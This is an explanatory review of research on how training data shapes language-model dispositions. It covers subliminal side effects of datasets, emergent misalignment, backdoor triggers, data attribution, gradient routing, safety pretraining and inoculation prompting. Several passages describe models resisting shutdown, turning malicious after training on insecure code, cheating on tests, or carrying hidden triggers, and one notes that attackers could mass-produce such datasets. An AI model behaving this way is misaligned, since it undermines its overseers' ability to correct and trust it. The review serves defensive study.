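Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, asked whether such cases are rare. They chose eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, acting distressed and speaking as if from the 19th century, and had programs search for datasets of about 150 questions and answers that would cause them. The search favoured data that reads like normal post-training material and does not reveal the effect to other language models. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 made a small Qwen3 model show the target behaviour more often than before. One of these datasets contains everyday questions with no connection to distress,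 but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets predicted the effects little better than chance.

The search was designed to find such datasets, so the total doesn't show how often ordinary data has side effects. The effects were often modest, and some did not recur when the team retrained the model. Still, Ye and colleagues found thousands with little difficulty, and someone with malicious intentions could run the same kind of search.

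Most of these effects carry over to other base models, unlike the owl preference. Of the datasets, 72 per cent had the same effect on all five other models the team tested, from the Qwen3 and Llama families. The share was 84 per cent for datasets whose effect every auditor model had guessed, and 53 per cent for those whose effect none had guessed. Effects that are harder to guess from the data may therefore depend more on the particular model.

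### From fine-tuning to pretraining

All of these results come from fine-tuning. The researchers took a model that could already write and converse, and trained it on a small dataset with one consistent pattern. Every batch therefore pushed the weights in the same direction, with no other examples to counteract it.

Pretraining differs in both respects. At the start, the model has not yet learned any characters to choose between. Later, a few thousand examples of insecure code would be scattered among billions of documents written by careful programmers, careless programmers and people who never write code. A backdoor's trigger appears only in the attacker's documents, but the whole corpus contains evidence about how a writer or an assistant generally behaves, so a small amount of narrow data should have little effect on what the model learns about that behavior.

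Two of Wang and colleagues' findings support this. When they trained on a mix of correct and incorrect advice, broad misalignment depended on the share of incorrect advice. A model made misaligned by insecure code lost the misalignment completely after training on about 200 harmless examples. A disposition that so few examples can remove is unlikely to survive months of training on other text. Blank and colleagues' result also gives reason to doubt that hidden preferences are transmitted in pretraining, which trains all the weights.

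None of this is a direct test. Settling the question would require pretraining two models from scratch, one with the narrow data and one without, as Souly and colleagues did for backdoors.

Such effects are more likely in midtraining, because by then the model has learned its characters and there is less text to dilute a narrow pattern. If an assistant built from an earlier checkpoint of the same model wrote the synthetic text, teacher and student would also have closely related weights. Developers choose midtraining data more carefully than crawled text, but they judge it largely by its content, which was a poor guide to its effects in these experiments.

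The corpus probably plays a larger part in emergent misalignment, because it is the source of the characters that later training brings out. Models without safety training also became misaligned, so the malicious character does not come from a failure of that training. Wang and colleagues built their sparse autoencoder from pretraining text because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining, and the features it found controlled the misaligned behaviour. Changing the corpus may not weaken the malicious character, since Tice and colleagues' aligned documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. Other researchers have tried changing the fine-tuning so that a model learns the narrow task without the character.

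## Predicting behaviour from the data and tracing it back

Researchers learned how owl numbers and insecure code affect a model by training on them and testing the result. It would be cheaper and safer to predict what a model will learn from a dataset before training on it. When a finished model behaves badly, its developer also needs to know which training documents caused the behaviour in order to remove them. Researchers call this data attribution. Prediction has to work without a trained model to examine, while attribution requires finding the responsible documents among perhaps billions.

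### Forecasts from a model's activations

The obvious way to predict how training data will change a model's behaviour is to read the data. A frontier language model that read a sample of Ye and colleagues' datasets predicted the side effect of training in 86 per cent of trials, compared with 63 per cent for machine-learning researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. But reading Cloud and colleagues' number sequences did not reveal the preference for owls that a model picked up from training on them.

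Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, looked for such hidden effects in a model's activations instead. They start with a model that has not yet trained on the dataset. They run each of the $n$ examples through it, record the activations at the last token in every layer, and average them:

$$h^{(l)}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{(l)}.$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the list of activations in layer $l$ for example $i$. Next they ask the model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is. While it answers, they add the average to its own activations $a^{(l)}$ in every layer:

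$$\tilde a^{(l)}=a^{(l)}+\alpha\,h^{(l)}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. If the model names pandas in 26 per cent of its answers with this addition, the forecast is that it will do so at the same rate after training. This is a form of steering and changes no weights, but the direction comes from the training examples, whereas steering methods usually contrast wanted and unwanted answers.

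The method can work only if the activations carry a trace of something the text does not mention, and Wang and colleagues found signs that they do. They compared examples written to instil a liking for New York with ordinary ones. The activations favoured the words "New York City" about equally in both sets for the first few tokens, but more strongly in the biased examples further into the text.

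The main test used four datasets like those in the subliminal learning experiments. People and language models had removed every example that seemed connected to the target. Wang and colleagues compared their forecasts with the results of fine-tuning Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the target.

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
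|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

A keyword search and GPT-4o detected nothing in any of the four datasets, so the forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are impressive. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but much too small, predicting a rise of fewer than 13 points when the actual rise was 89. The figure for New York was forecast to rise but collapsed after training. The hidden bias probably did not cause the collapse, because fine-tuning on ordinary control data lowered the figure even further, to 0.8 per cent. Something else about the fine-tuning seems to have lowered it, and the average of the data's activations did not predict that effect.

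The formula also has no term for the learning rate or the number of passes through the data, so there is little reason to expect it to predict the size of an effect correctly. With $\alpha=1$, the forecast was 15.6 per cent when four of the Reagan examples were averaged and 16.6 per cent when 256 were, while the training run used 8,747.

Two choices in the experiment make the method look better than it is. Wang and colleagues tried strengths between 0 and 8 and reported the best result, but a developer making a real forecast could not tell which strength was best. With 32 Reagan examples, the forecast was 18.8 per cent at strength 1, 21.4 per cent at strength 2 and 3.2 per cent at strength 3, where the model's output started to break down into repetition. Wang and colleagues also seem to have treated the largest forecast as the best, even when another was closer to the actual result. In a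 test of how often attacks get unsafe answers out of the model, training on harmless instructions raised the rate from 40.75 to 44.85 per cent. Strength 1 gave a forecast of 46.9 per cent, but they reported the 52.1 per cent from strength 2. Choosing the largest forecast will tend to predict a rise whatever the data.

Each dataset was also made to carry one bias, with no ordinary text mixed in, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture would be harder. If one example in a hundred carried the bias, the average would contain roughly a hundredth of the signal, and a web scrape is far more mixed than that. A more basic problem is that the weights are random at the start of pretraining, so there are no meaningful activations to average.

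The panda forecast took 449 seconds on one processor, and the fine-tuning it replaced took 2,519 seconds, or 42 minutes. When training is that quick, a developer can simply train the model and test it. A forecast would be more useful where training is expensive, but for the largest model in the study, which had 32 billion weights, the panda forecast was 23.2 per cent and the outcome was 63.4 per cent.

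### Forecasts from reading the data

Four datasets are too few to show how often forecasts are right. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, with over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Each question asks whether training a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure significantly more common, and increase it by more than harmless fine-tuning would. They measured the failures with multiple-choice questions, and reserved the five strongest models and some of the datasets for the final test.

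Frontier models did badly when Chen and colleagues simply showed them examples from a dataset and asked for a probability. On test questions balanced so that guessing would score 50 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8 per cent and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0. Models asked to forecast how training would affect them did worse than chance.

Chen and colleagues got better results by splitting up the question. A language model inspects the dataset and rates how deliberately it pushes towards each kind of failure. A simple statistical formula then combines four numbers:

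- the rating for the failure in question
- the highest rating for any failure
- how often this failure appeared in earlier training runs
- how often the model already gives the bad answer

This raised the score to 69.7 per cent. The formula relies almost entirely on the highest rating for any failure, so in practice the forecast depends on whether the data looks corrupt in some way, not on what the corruption is about. That fits emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice about cars also gives bad advice about money. The formula would not help with a list of numbers in which the auditor sees nothing wrong.

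They also used the ratings to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real dataset of conversations. Models trained on the rest usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but did little better when an auditing program tested their behaviour in conversation. For now, a developer could use these forecasts to decide which fine-tuning datasets to examine more closely, but not to declare one safe.

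### Matching the words

The simplest way to trace a model's answer is to search the training text for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of that data in an average of 4.46 seconds per answer.

The search is fast because the developers sorted the corpus in advance. In effect, they listed the text that runs from each token to the end, then put the list in alphabetical order. Any phrase in the corpus begins at least one entry, so a program can find it by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. For 4.6 trillion entries, this takes about 42 halvings.

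1. For each position in the model's answer, the tool finds the longest run of words that also appears in the training data, and discards runs that lie inside longer ones.
2. It keeps the runs least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common each of their tokens is. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the developers' test, keeps 23.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each run.
4. It merges overlapping runs and repeated documents.
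5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the whole conversation.

When OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can find the words in the training data, open the page they came from and judge whether to trust it. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o rated the top document's relevance 1.82 on average.

A match shows that the words were in the corpus. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. If a sentence about the Space Needle appears on hundreds of pages, deleting the ten displayed would probably change nothing. The model might also have produced a common phrase from its general knowledge of English rather than from any page that contains it.

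The tool can also miss a document that did matter, because the model learned from it but worded its output differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this by renaming the variables in passages of code and then searching for the source. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the match into short pieces that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first. Word matching therefore can't trace subliminal learning, where the student's answer about owls shares no words with the numbers that caused it.

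### Estimating a document's influence

A developer could measure a document's effect directly by removing it from the training data, retraining the model and comparing the two models. Doing that for every document would take as many training runs as there are documents. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate this effect from the finished model.

Suppose training has reached the weights that minimise the average loss $J$ over $N$ documents, so that the gradient of $J$ is zero. Now give one document $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The new minimum is where

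$$\nabla J(\theta)+\epsilon\,\nabla L_z(\theta)=0.$$

For a small $\epsilon$, the weights have to move by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L_z$ to get there. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. Multiplying this movement by the gradient for some query $q$, such as a sentence the model has written, gives the change in the loss on that query:

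$$\Delta L_q\approx-\epsilon\,\nabla L_q^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L_z .$$

Setting $\epsilon=1/N$ estimates the effect of adding another copy of the document, and $\epsilon=-1/N$ the effect of removing it. Without $H^{-1}$, the estimate reduces to the product $g_a\cdot g_b$, which describes how one training step on a passage affects the model's behaviour on another passage. The Hessian corrects for the rest of the corpus, which constrains the parameters more in some directions than in others.

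A model with one weight shows the calculation. Let its loss on a number $x$ be $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$, and train it on 1, 2, 3 and 6. The best weight is their average, 3. We want to know how much the 6 contributes to the loss on a new number, 0, which is $\tfrac12\times3^2=4.5$. The gradient is 3 for the query and $3-6=-3$ for the 6, and $H$ is 1. Removing the 6 means $\epsilon=-\tfrac14$, so the estimated change is

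$$-\left(-\tfrac14\right)\times3\times1\times(-3)=-2.25 .$$

Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives a weight of 2 and a loss of 2, so the loss falls by 2.5. The estimate is slightly too small, and the gap would shrink with more training data.

Language models break the assumptions behind this. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and a large network has many different settings of the weights with equally low loss, so retraining need not return to the same one. The Hessian is also far too big, with about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries for a model with 52 billion weights.

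In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) nevertheless applied the method to models of that size by approximating the Hessian separately for each layer. In one query, an assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would rather go on existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about colonial bishops and an Israeli coalition government. For the 52-billion-weight model, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which the computer Hal asks why its crew cannot stay, followed by a story about a man dying of thirst in the desert.

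This looks like evidence that stories about AI influence how models talk about shutdown. The story of the man in the desert also suggests that the relevant stories need not be about AI. But Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the corpus, and did not retrain the model without the Hal scene. They explain that their figures estimate what would happen if the model trained a little more on a passage while staying close to its current weights and outputs, rather than the result of retraining. They also found that influence was spread over many passages, so deleting any one of them would probably make little difference.

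### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) extended the search to all of a model's training data. The model had 8 billion weights, and the data contained 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, compresses the gradient for each passage to 65,536 numbers and stores them in an index, which took up 87 terabytes. At the same ratio, an index for OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens would need about 2,500 terabytes.

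Researchers tested TrackStar on facts, such as the city in which somebody died. Ordinary text search was much better at finding passages that state the fact. But when they trained the model for one more step on the passages each method had found, those from TrackStar raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, and those from text search by 0.83. The passages that most influence an answer are often not the ones a person would cite for it.

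For example, the model correctly completed a sentence about the death of Alemayehu Shumye with "Addis Ababa". The top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed from the first name, in which case the passage is a good clue to how it arrived at the answer. Other results were noise, such as the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded, which advertised a podcast about comics.

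Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026), in *Concept Influence*, try to avoid relying on such surface similarities by replacing the single query with a direction in the model's activations that represents a whole trait. Simplified versions of their method traced emergent misalignment about as well as ordinary influence functions and ran more than ten times as fast.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

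An influence score predicts the effect of training data, and researchers can check the prediction in small models by retraining them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of four methods of computing these scores. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on different selections of that text, and correlated the predicted changes in loss with the real ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that a method had ranked the results perfectly.

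| Method | What it needs | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | A complete record of the training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Several saved copies of the model from the run | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC, used by Grosse and colleagues | The finished model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The finished model and compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC is so accurate because it works backwards through every step of training, without assuming that training ended at a minimum of the loss. It therefore needs control of the training run. If a published model comes with only its final weights, MAGIC can explain only later fine-tuning. The method that scales best to a whole pretraining corpus is the least accurate of the four. Nora Belrose, one of the developers of this software, and Quintin Pope have argued that access to a network's internals makes AI easy to control. The table suggests that the finished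 weights alone are a poor guide to where a behaviour came from.

Given the right access, attribution can guide filtering. Quirke and colleagues took a filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuned it on the biology that had been filtered out, and used MAGIC to score every token. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10 per cent of tokens raised the loss on biology questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10 per cent were removed. They also cite an experiment on emergent misalignment in which removing the examples that attribution picked out worked at least as well as removing those that a harmful-text classifier flagged.

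Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on pretraining in *Under the Influence*. They removed all the sentences they could find that contained a certain grammatical construction or supported a certain fact, and trained small models with and without them. For the cases that only the model trained on all the data got right, they tested whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-scoring results had the right construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the share was at most 30 per cent, while a plain text search scored 100 per cent. For facts, the share was at most 35 per cent.

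Not every miss is an error, since "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but may well help a model learn that boys go with "himself". It is also hard to tell where a model learned a fact. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they found that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one, accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia supports fell by only 3.2 points, from 20.5 per cent. The models evidently got most of their right answers from other text or by informed guessing. The project used 1,730 hours of processor time for corpora of at most 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers trained each model only once, although influence scores can change from one training run to the next.

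Even an accurate attribution score measures only the effect it was designed to measure. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the effect of removing a document from the effects of giving it more weight or replacing the whole mixture. A model may have learned a great deal from a document and have nothing left to learn from it, so a high score is no reason to train the model on more of the same.

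In a 2025 study, Coalson and colleagues traced toxic output from a model with 160 million weights back to its training data, scoring each document by its estimated contribution. Deleting the 10 per cent of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by 10 per cent at most. Deleting half the corpus reduced it by a third, but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed up toxic passages with common words and stray tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues scored individual tokens instead and penalised about 2 per cent of them during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

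The tokens chosen with the small model also worked for models of up to 1 billion weights, so a developer might do the compute-heavy tracing on a small model and apply the result to a larger run. Matlin and colleagues note that all these models trained on the same slice of text, and that nobody has yet compared the method with a low-compute token classifier like Rathi and Radford's when both use the same total compute.

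## Changing how a model learns from the same text

Coalson and colleagues' token penalties and Rathi and Radford's loss masking both change what a model learns without removing text from the corpus. Changes to the learning rule might therefore let a developer limit what a model learns from a web scrape that nobody can clean properly. The method would have to work in the pretraining of a large model, and it also matters whether someone has to know in advance which text to treat differently.

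### Confining a subject to part of the network

In ordinary training, every passage can change every weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) made text about one subject change only a chosen part of the network. Deleting that part after training should then delete what the model had learned about the subject. (Cloud later worked on the owl experiments too.)

A training program calculates gradients backwards, from the loss through each unit of the network to the units that feed it. Gradient routing multiplies each link in this calculation by a number $\alpha$, which depends on the passage:

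$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{v,u}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

Here $v$ is a unit, the sum runs over the units $u$ that $v$ feeds into, and the tildes mark the altered gradient. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is the usual chain rule. If an $\alpha$ is 0, the network learns nothing from the passage through that link, though it still uses the link to make its prediction.

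Researchers trained a model with 303 million weights so that learning from the word "California" could change most of the layers only through a single number in their activations. After training, that number was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had given those words no special treatment.

The team then tried to remove stories about forests and trees from a small model trained on children's stories. When only some of these stories were labelled, deleting the chosen part of the network removed more than filtering out the labelled stories. When all of them were labelled, filtering was the hardest to undo by retraining. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

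The largest test used a model with 700 million weights and 20 words related to virology. Deleting the chosen part raised the loss on biology papers by 1.69, but raised it even more on ordinary web text, by 1.94. The team repaired most of this damage with 32 steps of training on ordinary text. After some retraining on biology, the loss on biology papers was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text.

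#### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, simplified the method and tested it against filtering. They divide the weights into a small part $\theta_F$, which they will later delete, and the rest, $\theta_R$. When a passage has a label saying that it belongs to the unwanted subject, the update is

$$\theta_F \leftarrow \theta_F-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_F}L,\qquad \theta_R\leftarrow\theta_R .$$

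For passages labelled as harmful, the program calculates the whole gradient, then replaces the entries for $\theta_R$ with zeros. For passages labelled as harmless, it switches $\theta_F$ off while the model makes its predictions, so that the other weights learn to work without it. Passages with no label train all the weights as usual. After training, the developer permanently sets $\theta_F$ to zero.

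An unlabelled passage on the unwanted subject can teach the rest of the network less than it would in ordinary training. Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation, which they call absorption. Suppose the subject is Spanish, and an unlabelled sentence ends in "gato". If the model gives that word a probability of 0.01, the slope of the loss with respect to the word's score is $0.01-1=-0.99$, which pushes strongly on all the weights involved. But if $\theta_F$ has already learned from labelled text to predict "gato" with a probability of 0.9, the slope is only $-0.1$, so the other weights have little error left to learn from.

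Shilov and colleagues measured how well this works in a model with 64 million weights, trained on stories in English and Spanish. They removed the labels from a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.007,$$

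whereas with filtering the corresponding figure is 1 by definition, because a model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. There was a price in English, however. With 1 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model ended up about as good at English as a filtered model was four-fifths of the way through training.

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so they had ordinary errors, and articles on other subjects also contained some biology. They compared their method with a weak filter that deleted only biology articles and a strict one that also deleted medicine, chemistry and earth science. The model trained with their method was worse at biology than either filtered model. On the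 neighbouring subjects it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. Its loss on general subjects was slightly higher than an unfiltered model's, as if about 5 per cent of the computation had been wasted.

The deletion was about as hard to reverse as filtering. Teaching the model biology again took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 92 million after strict filtering and 85 million after weak filtering. Reversing a common unlearning method applied to a finished model took only 13 million. Wikipedia's biology articles come to roughly 137 million tokens, so an attacker would need a large share of the original text. The model may have been slow to relearn biology partly because it was slightly worse in general. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match its general loss, and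 the two relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages.

Shilov and colleagues trained their models from scratch, but the largest is about a twenty-seventh the size of the models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data, and too weak to be tested for dangerous knowledge. Absorption also requires someone to label enough text on the subject to get it started. It can still work when the labels miss a good deal, whereas Rathi and Radford's token filtering was sensitive to even small errors. But absorption can't help against a backdoor that nobody has discovered, because there is no labelled example to attract the unlabelled ones.

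A single training run produces both a complete model for trusted users and a restricted one for the public, which is a practical advantage over filtering.

### Labelling text as good or bad

A developer can also keep the learning rule unchanged and add labels to the training text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a "good" or "bad" marker before every sentence, based on its score from an automatic toxicity classifier. They trained the model on the marked text with the usual next-token loss. When they used the model, they began each passage with the good marker.

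In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to imitate the whole mixture of text:

$$P(x)=P(\text{good})\,P(x\mid\text{good})+P(\text{bad})\,P(x\mid\text{bad}).$$

When markers label the training text as good or bad, the model learns $P(x\mid\text{good})$ and $P(x\mid\text{bad})$ as separate distributions, and the developer samples only from the first. The model still learns grammar, facts and what toxicity looks like from the bad text. Mohri and colleagues suggested that a large model can already tell bad text from good by its surroundings, and a marker makes this easier.

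Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of the models' output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with markers, and performance on other tasks hardly changed. They ran similar tests on leaking personal details and on breaking a style guide for Python code. Filtering also worked well, and produced the code that best followed the style guide, but on both of these tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method they tried.

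Another experiment tested whether the markers had to be present from the start of training. A model trained with markers throughout scored 0.0013 on personal details, where lower is better. A model trained normally for the first half and with markers for the second scored 0.0018, and adding the markers later still widened the gap. None of the models was safe against a determined attacker. Every model's output kept getting worse over ten rounds of an automated search for prompts that drew out bad text.

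#### Safety Pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined a marker with changes to the text itself, in models of 1.7 billion weights. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and treated them according to the score:

1. A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to explain the sensitive material. A page offering a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows.
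2. Pages with scores of 4 and 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons.
3. Some of these dialogues became articles about the ethics of the subject.
4. Unsafe text that stayed in the corpus had a warning marker inserted at random places, amounting to 5 per cent of its length.

When the finished model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations at each step, checks how likely each is to be followed by the warning marker, and discards the half for which the marker is most likely.

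To measure the effect, Maini and colleagues gave all the models the same assistant training, including examples of refusing harmful requests. This made nearly every attack fail, regardless of how the model had been pretrained. They then trained the models a little more on harmless mathematics problems, which is known to weaken refusals, and attacked them again.

| Pretraining text | Attacks that succeeded |
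|---|---|
| Unfiltered by safety score | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With articles on ethics added | 20.0% |
| With the warning marker and search | 8.4% |

Keeping only the safest pages made the model easier to attack, which agrees with other evidence that filtering is a poor way to change a disposition. Most of the improvement before the last row came from new synthetic text, so it should be grouped with Tice and colleagues' results on adding examples of good behaviour. The last row is the best evidence for the marker. When Maini and colleagues added the marker only after pretraining, about 30 per cent of attacks succeeded, nearly four times as many as when they used it from the start.

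That last improvement also depends on the search procedure. Anyone with a copy of the weights can skip the search, just as they could prompt Korbak and colleagues' model with the bad marker.

This method has come closer to commercial scale than any other that marks or routes text. Korbak and colleagues cite good results against toxicity from the technical report for PaLM 2, a large Google model from 2023 that had markers on only a fraction of its pretraining text. But like filtering, the method needs a classifier to judge the whole corpus. It also has no obvious equivalent of absorption. If the classifier misses a toxic sentence, the method marks it as good, and the model learns that good text is sometimes toxic.

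### Asking for bad behaviour during training

In October 2025, two teams published papers called *Inoculation Prompting* that describe the same method. When training examples show an unwanted behaviour, the developer adds an instruction asking for that behaviour, trains the model on the examples, and leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. This usually makes the model better, although one might expect it to make the model worse.

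Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested it on two harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any instruction, the model learned both habits and applied them to other questions. When every example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model still often answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

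The next experiments tested emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still wrote insecure code, but gave far fewer malicious answers to unrelated questions than models trained without it. The same instruction also reduced misalignment from training on examples of cheating on tasks, and even from training on odd tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

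#### Why it works

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose a model is asked a question in English and gives the first word of the Spanish answer a probability of 0.001. The slope of the loss is then $-0.999$, and training pushes the weights hard towards Spanish. With the instruction, the probability might already be 0.98 and the slope only $-0.02$. The instruction leaves the capital letters as surprising as before, so the model still learns them.

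This can also be explained in terms of personas. If the prompt has already said that the assistant is malicious, a hidden flaw in its code adds no information about which character is speaking, so training on that code need not change the model's default character. The classroom control in Betley and colleagues' experiment works the same way. The same explanation may apply in reverse to Kutasov and colleagues' work, where deleting the instructions behind Claude's good answers left the model to learn the behaviour as its default.

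Tan and colleagues tested the explanation by varying the instruction. An instruction that resembled a successful one but did not mention the flaws in the code had no effect. In another test, they taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" answers in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in four other settings, including flattery and toxic replies. They measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the behaviour before training. In four of five cases, instructions that brought it out more strongly tended to be better at preventing it later, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

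The fifth case was Qwen 2 7B, a base model trained on programs written to pass one visible test and fail on everything else. None of the instructions made the model cheat before this training, probably because it had not learned to follow instructions, but using them in training still reduced cheating. With two of the four main instructions, a model trained entirely on cheating programs wrote more correct programs than it had before training. The explanation doesn't neatly account for why training with these instructions reduced cheating when they hadn't made the model cheat beforehand, although an instruction could make a cheating program more probable without making it the model's usual answer.

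#### When it fails

The exact wording of an instruction can matter a lot. Wichers and colleagues reduced flattery with the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct", but it was much less effective when they changed "Behave" to "Respond".

A more serious problem is that a prompt like the one used in training may still trigger the behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning that made models identify as Hitler. When the training prompts included an instruction to answer personal questions as some well-known person of the 20th century might have, the finished model never identified as Hitler when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). With the training instruction restored, it identified as Hitler 90 per cent of the time, and slight rewordings of the instruction also brought the behaviour back.

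Inoculation had the same weakness when it was used to reduce misaligned answers. It cut their rate from 11 per cent to 2 per cent, but the inoculated model's rate rose to 13 per cent under some prompts. After training with a different instruction, even asking the model to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character significantly increased misalignment. A developer who tested such a model only with ordinary prompts would think it much safer than it is.

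In this respect, inoculation resembles a backdoor that the developer installed by accident. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts most likely to bring the behaviour back produce activations similar to those of the training instruction. Similarity in activations predicted these prompts better than similarity in wording did, so a developer could use it to choose which prompts to test. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible repair, which trains the model further to answer a prompt containing the training instruction as it would answer the same prompt without it.

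#### Labels and scale

To use inoculation, the developer has to know what the unwanted behaviour is, but doesn't have to label which examples contain it. Wichers and colleagues also put the instruction in front of clean data and found no significant loss in the skills they were training, though in one setting the model became worse at following instructions.

Tan and colleagues also used the method against a backdoor. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger and 6,000 of secure code without one. An instruction saying that the assistant was malicious only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" made the trigger largely ineffective, although the instruction did not name the trigger or mark the planted examples. An instruction that mentioned only malice was much less effective. The developer still had to suspect a backdoor and guess correctly that it would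 make the model malicious.

Both teams worked with fine-tuning. The method can't be used at the start of pretraining, because the model can't yet understand an instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies it in midtraining, using an invented quarantine word to mark the context in which bad behaviour belongs. The method had the same weakness there, because every test prompt containing the quarantine word made the model more misaligned. Prompts that negated the instruction, or replaced the word with an English synonym, often did so too, so the model had evidently not learned a precise rule about when to misbehave.

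### The optimiser and the order of the text

Every training run also involves choices unrelated to labels, such as the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. For the leading models listed in *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025), every developer that disclosed its pretraining optimiser used a version of Adam or Muon. Adam scales the step separately for each weight. Muon treats the weights between two layers as a table and evens out the strength of the update across directions, so that the model learns many patterns at once instead of the strongest first.

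*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) argues that this can be a disadvantage, because a model that learns simple patterns first may discover a structure that several tasks share. In small artificial tasks, a model trained with a simplified Muon reduced its error quickly but tended to learn related things separately, and what it learned did not carry over to new cases. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) takes the opposite view.

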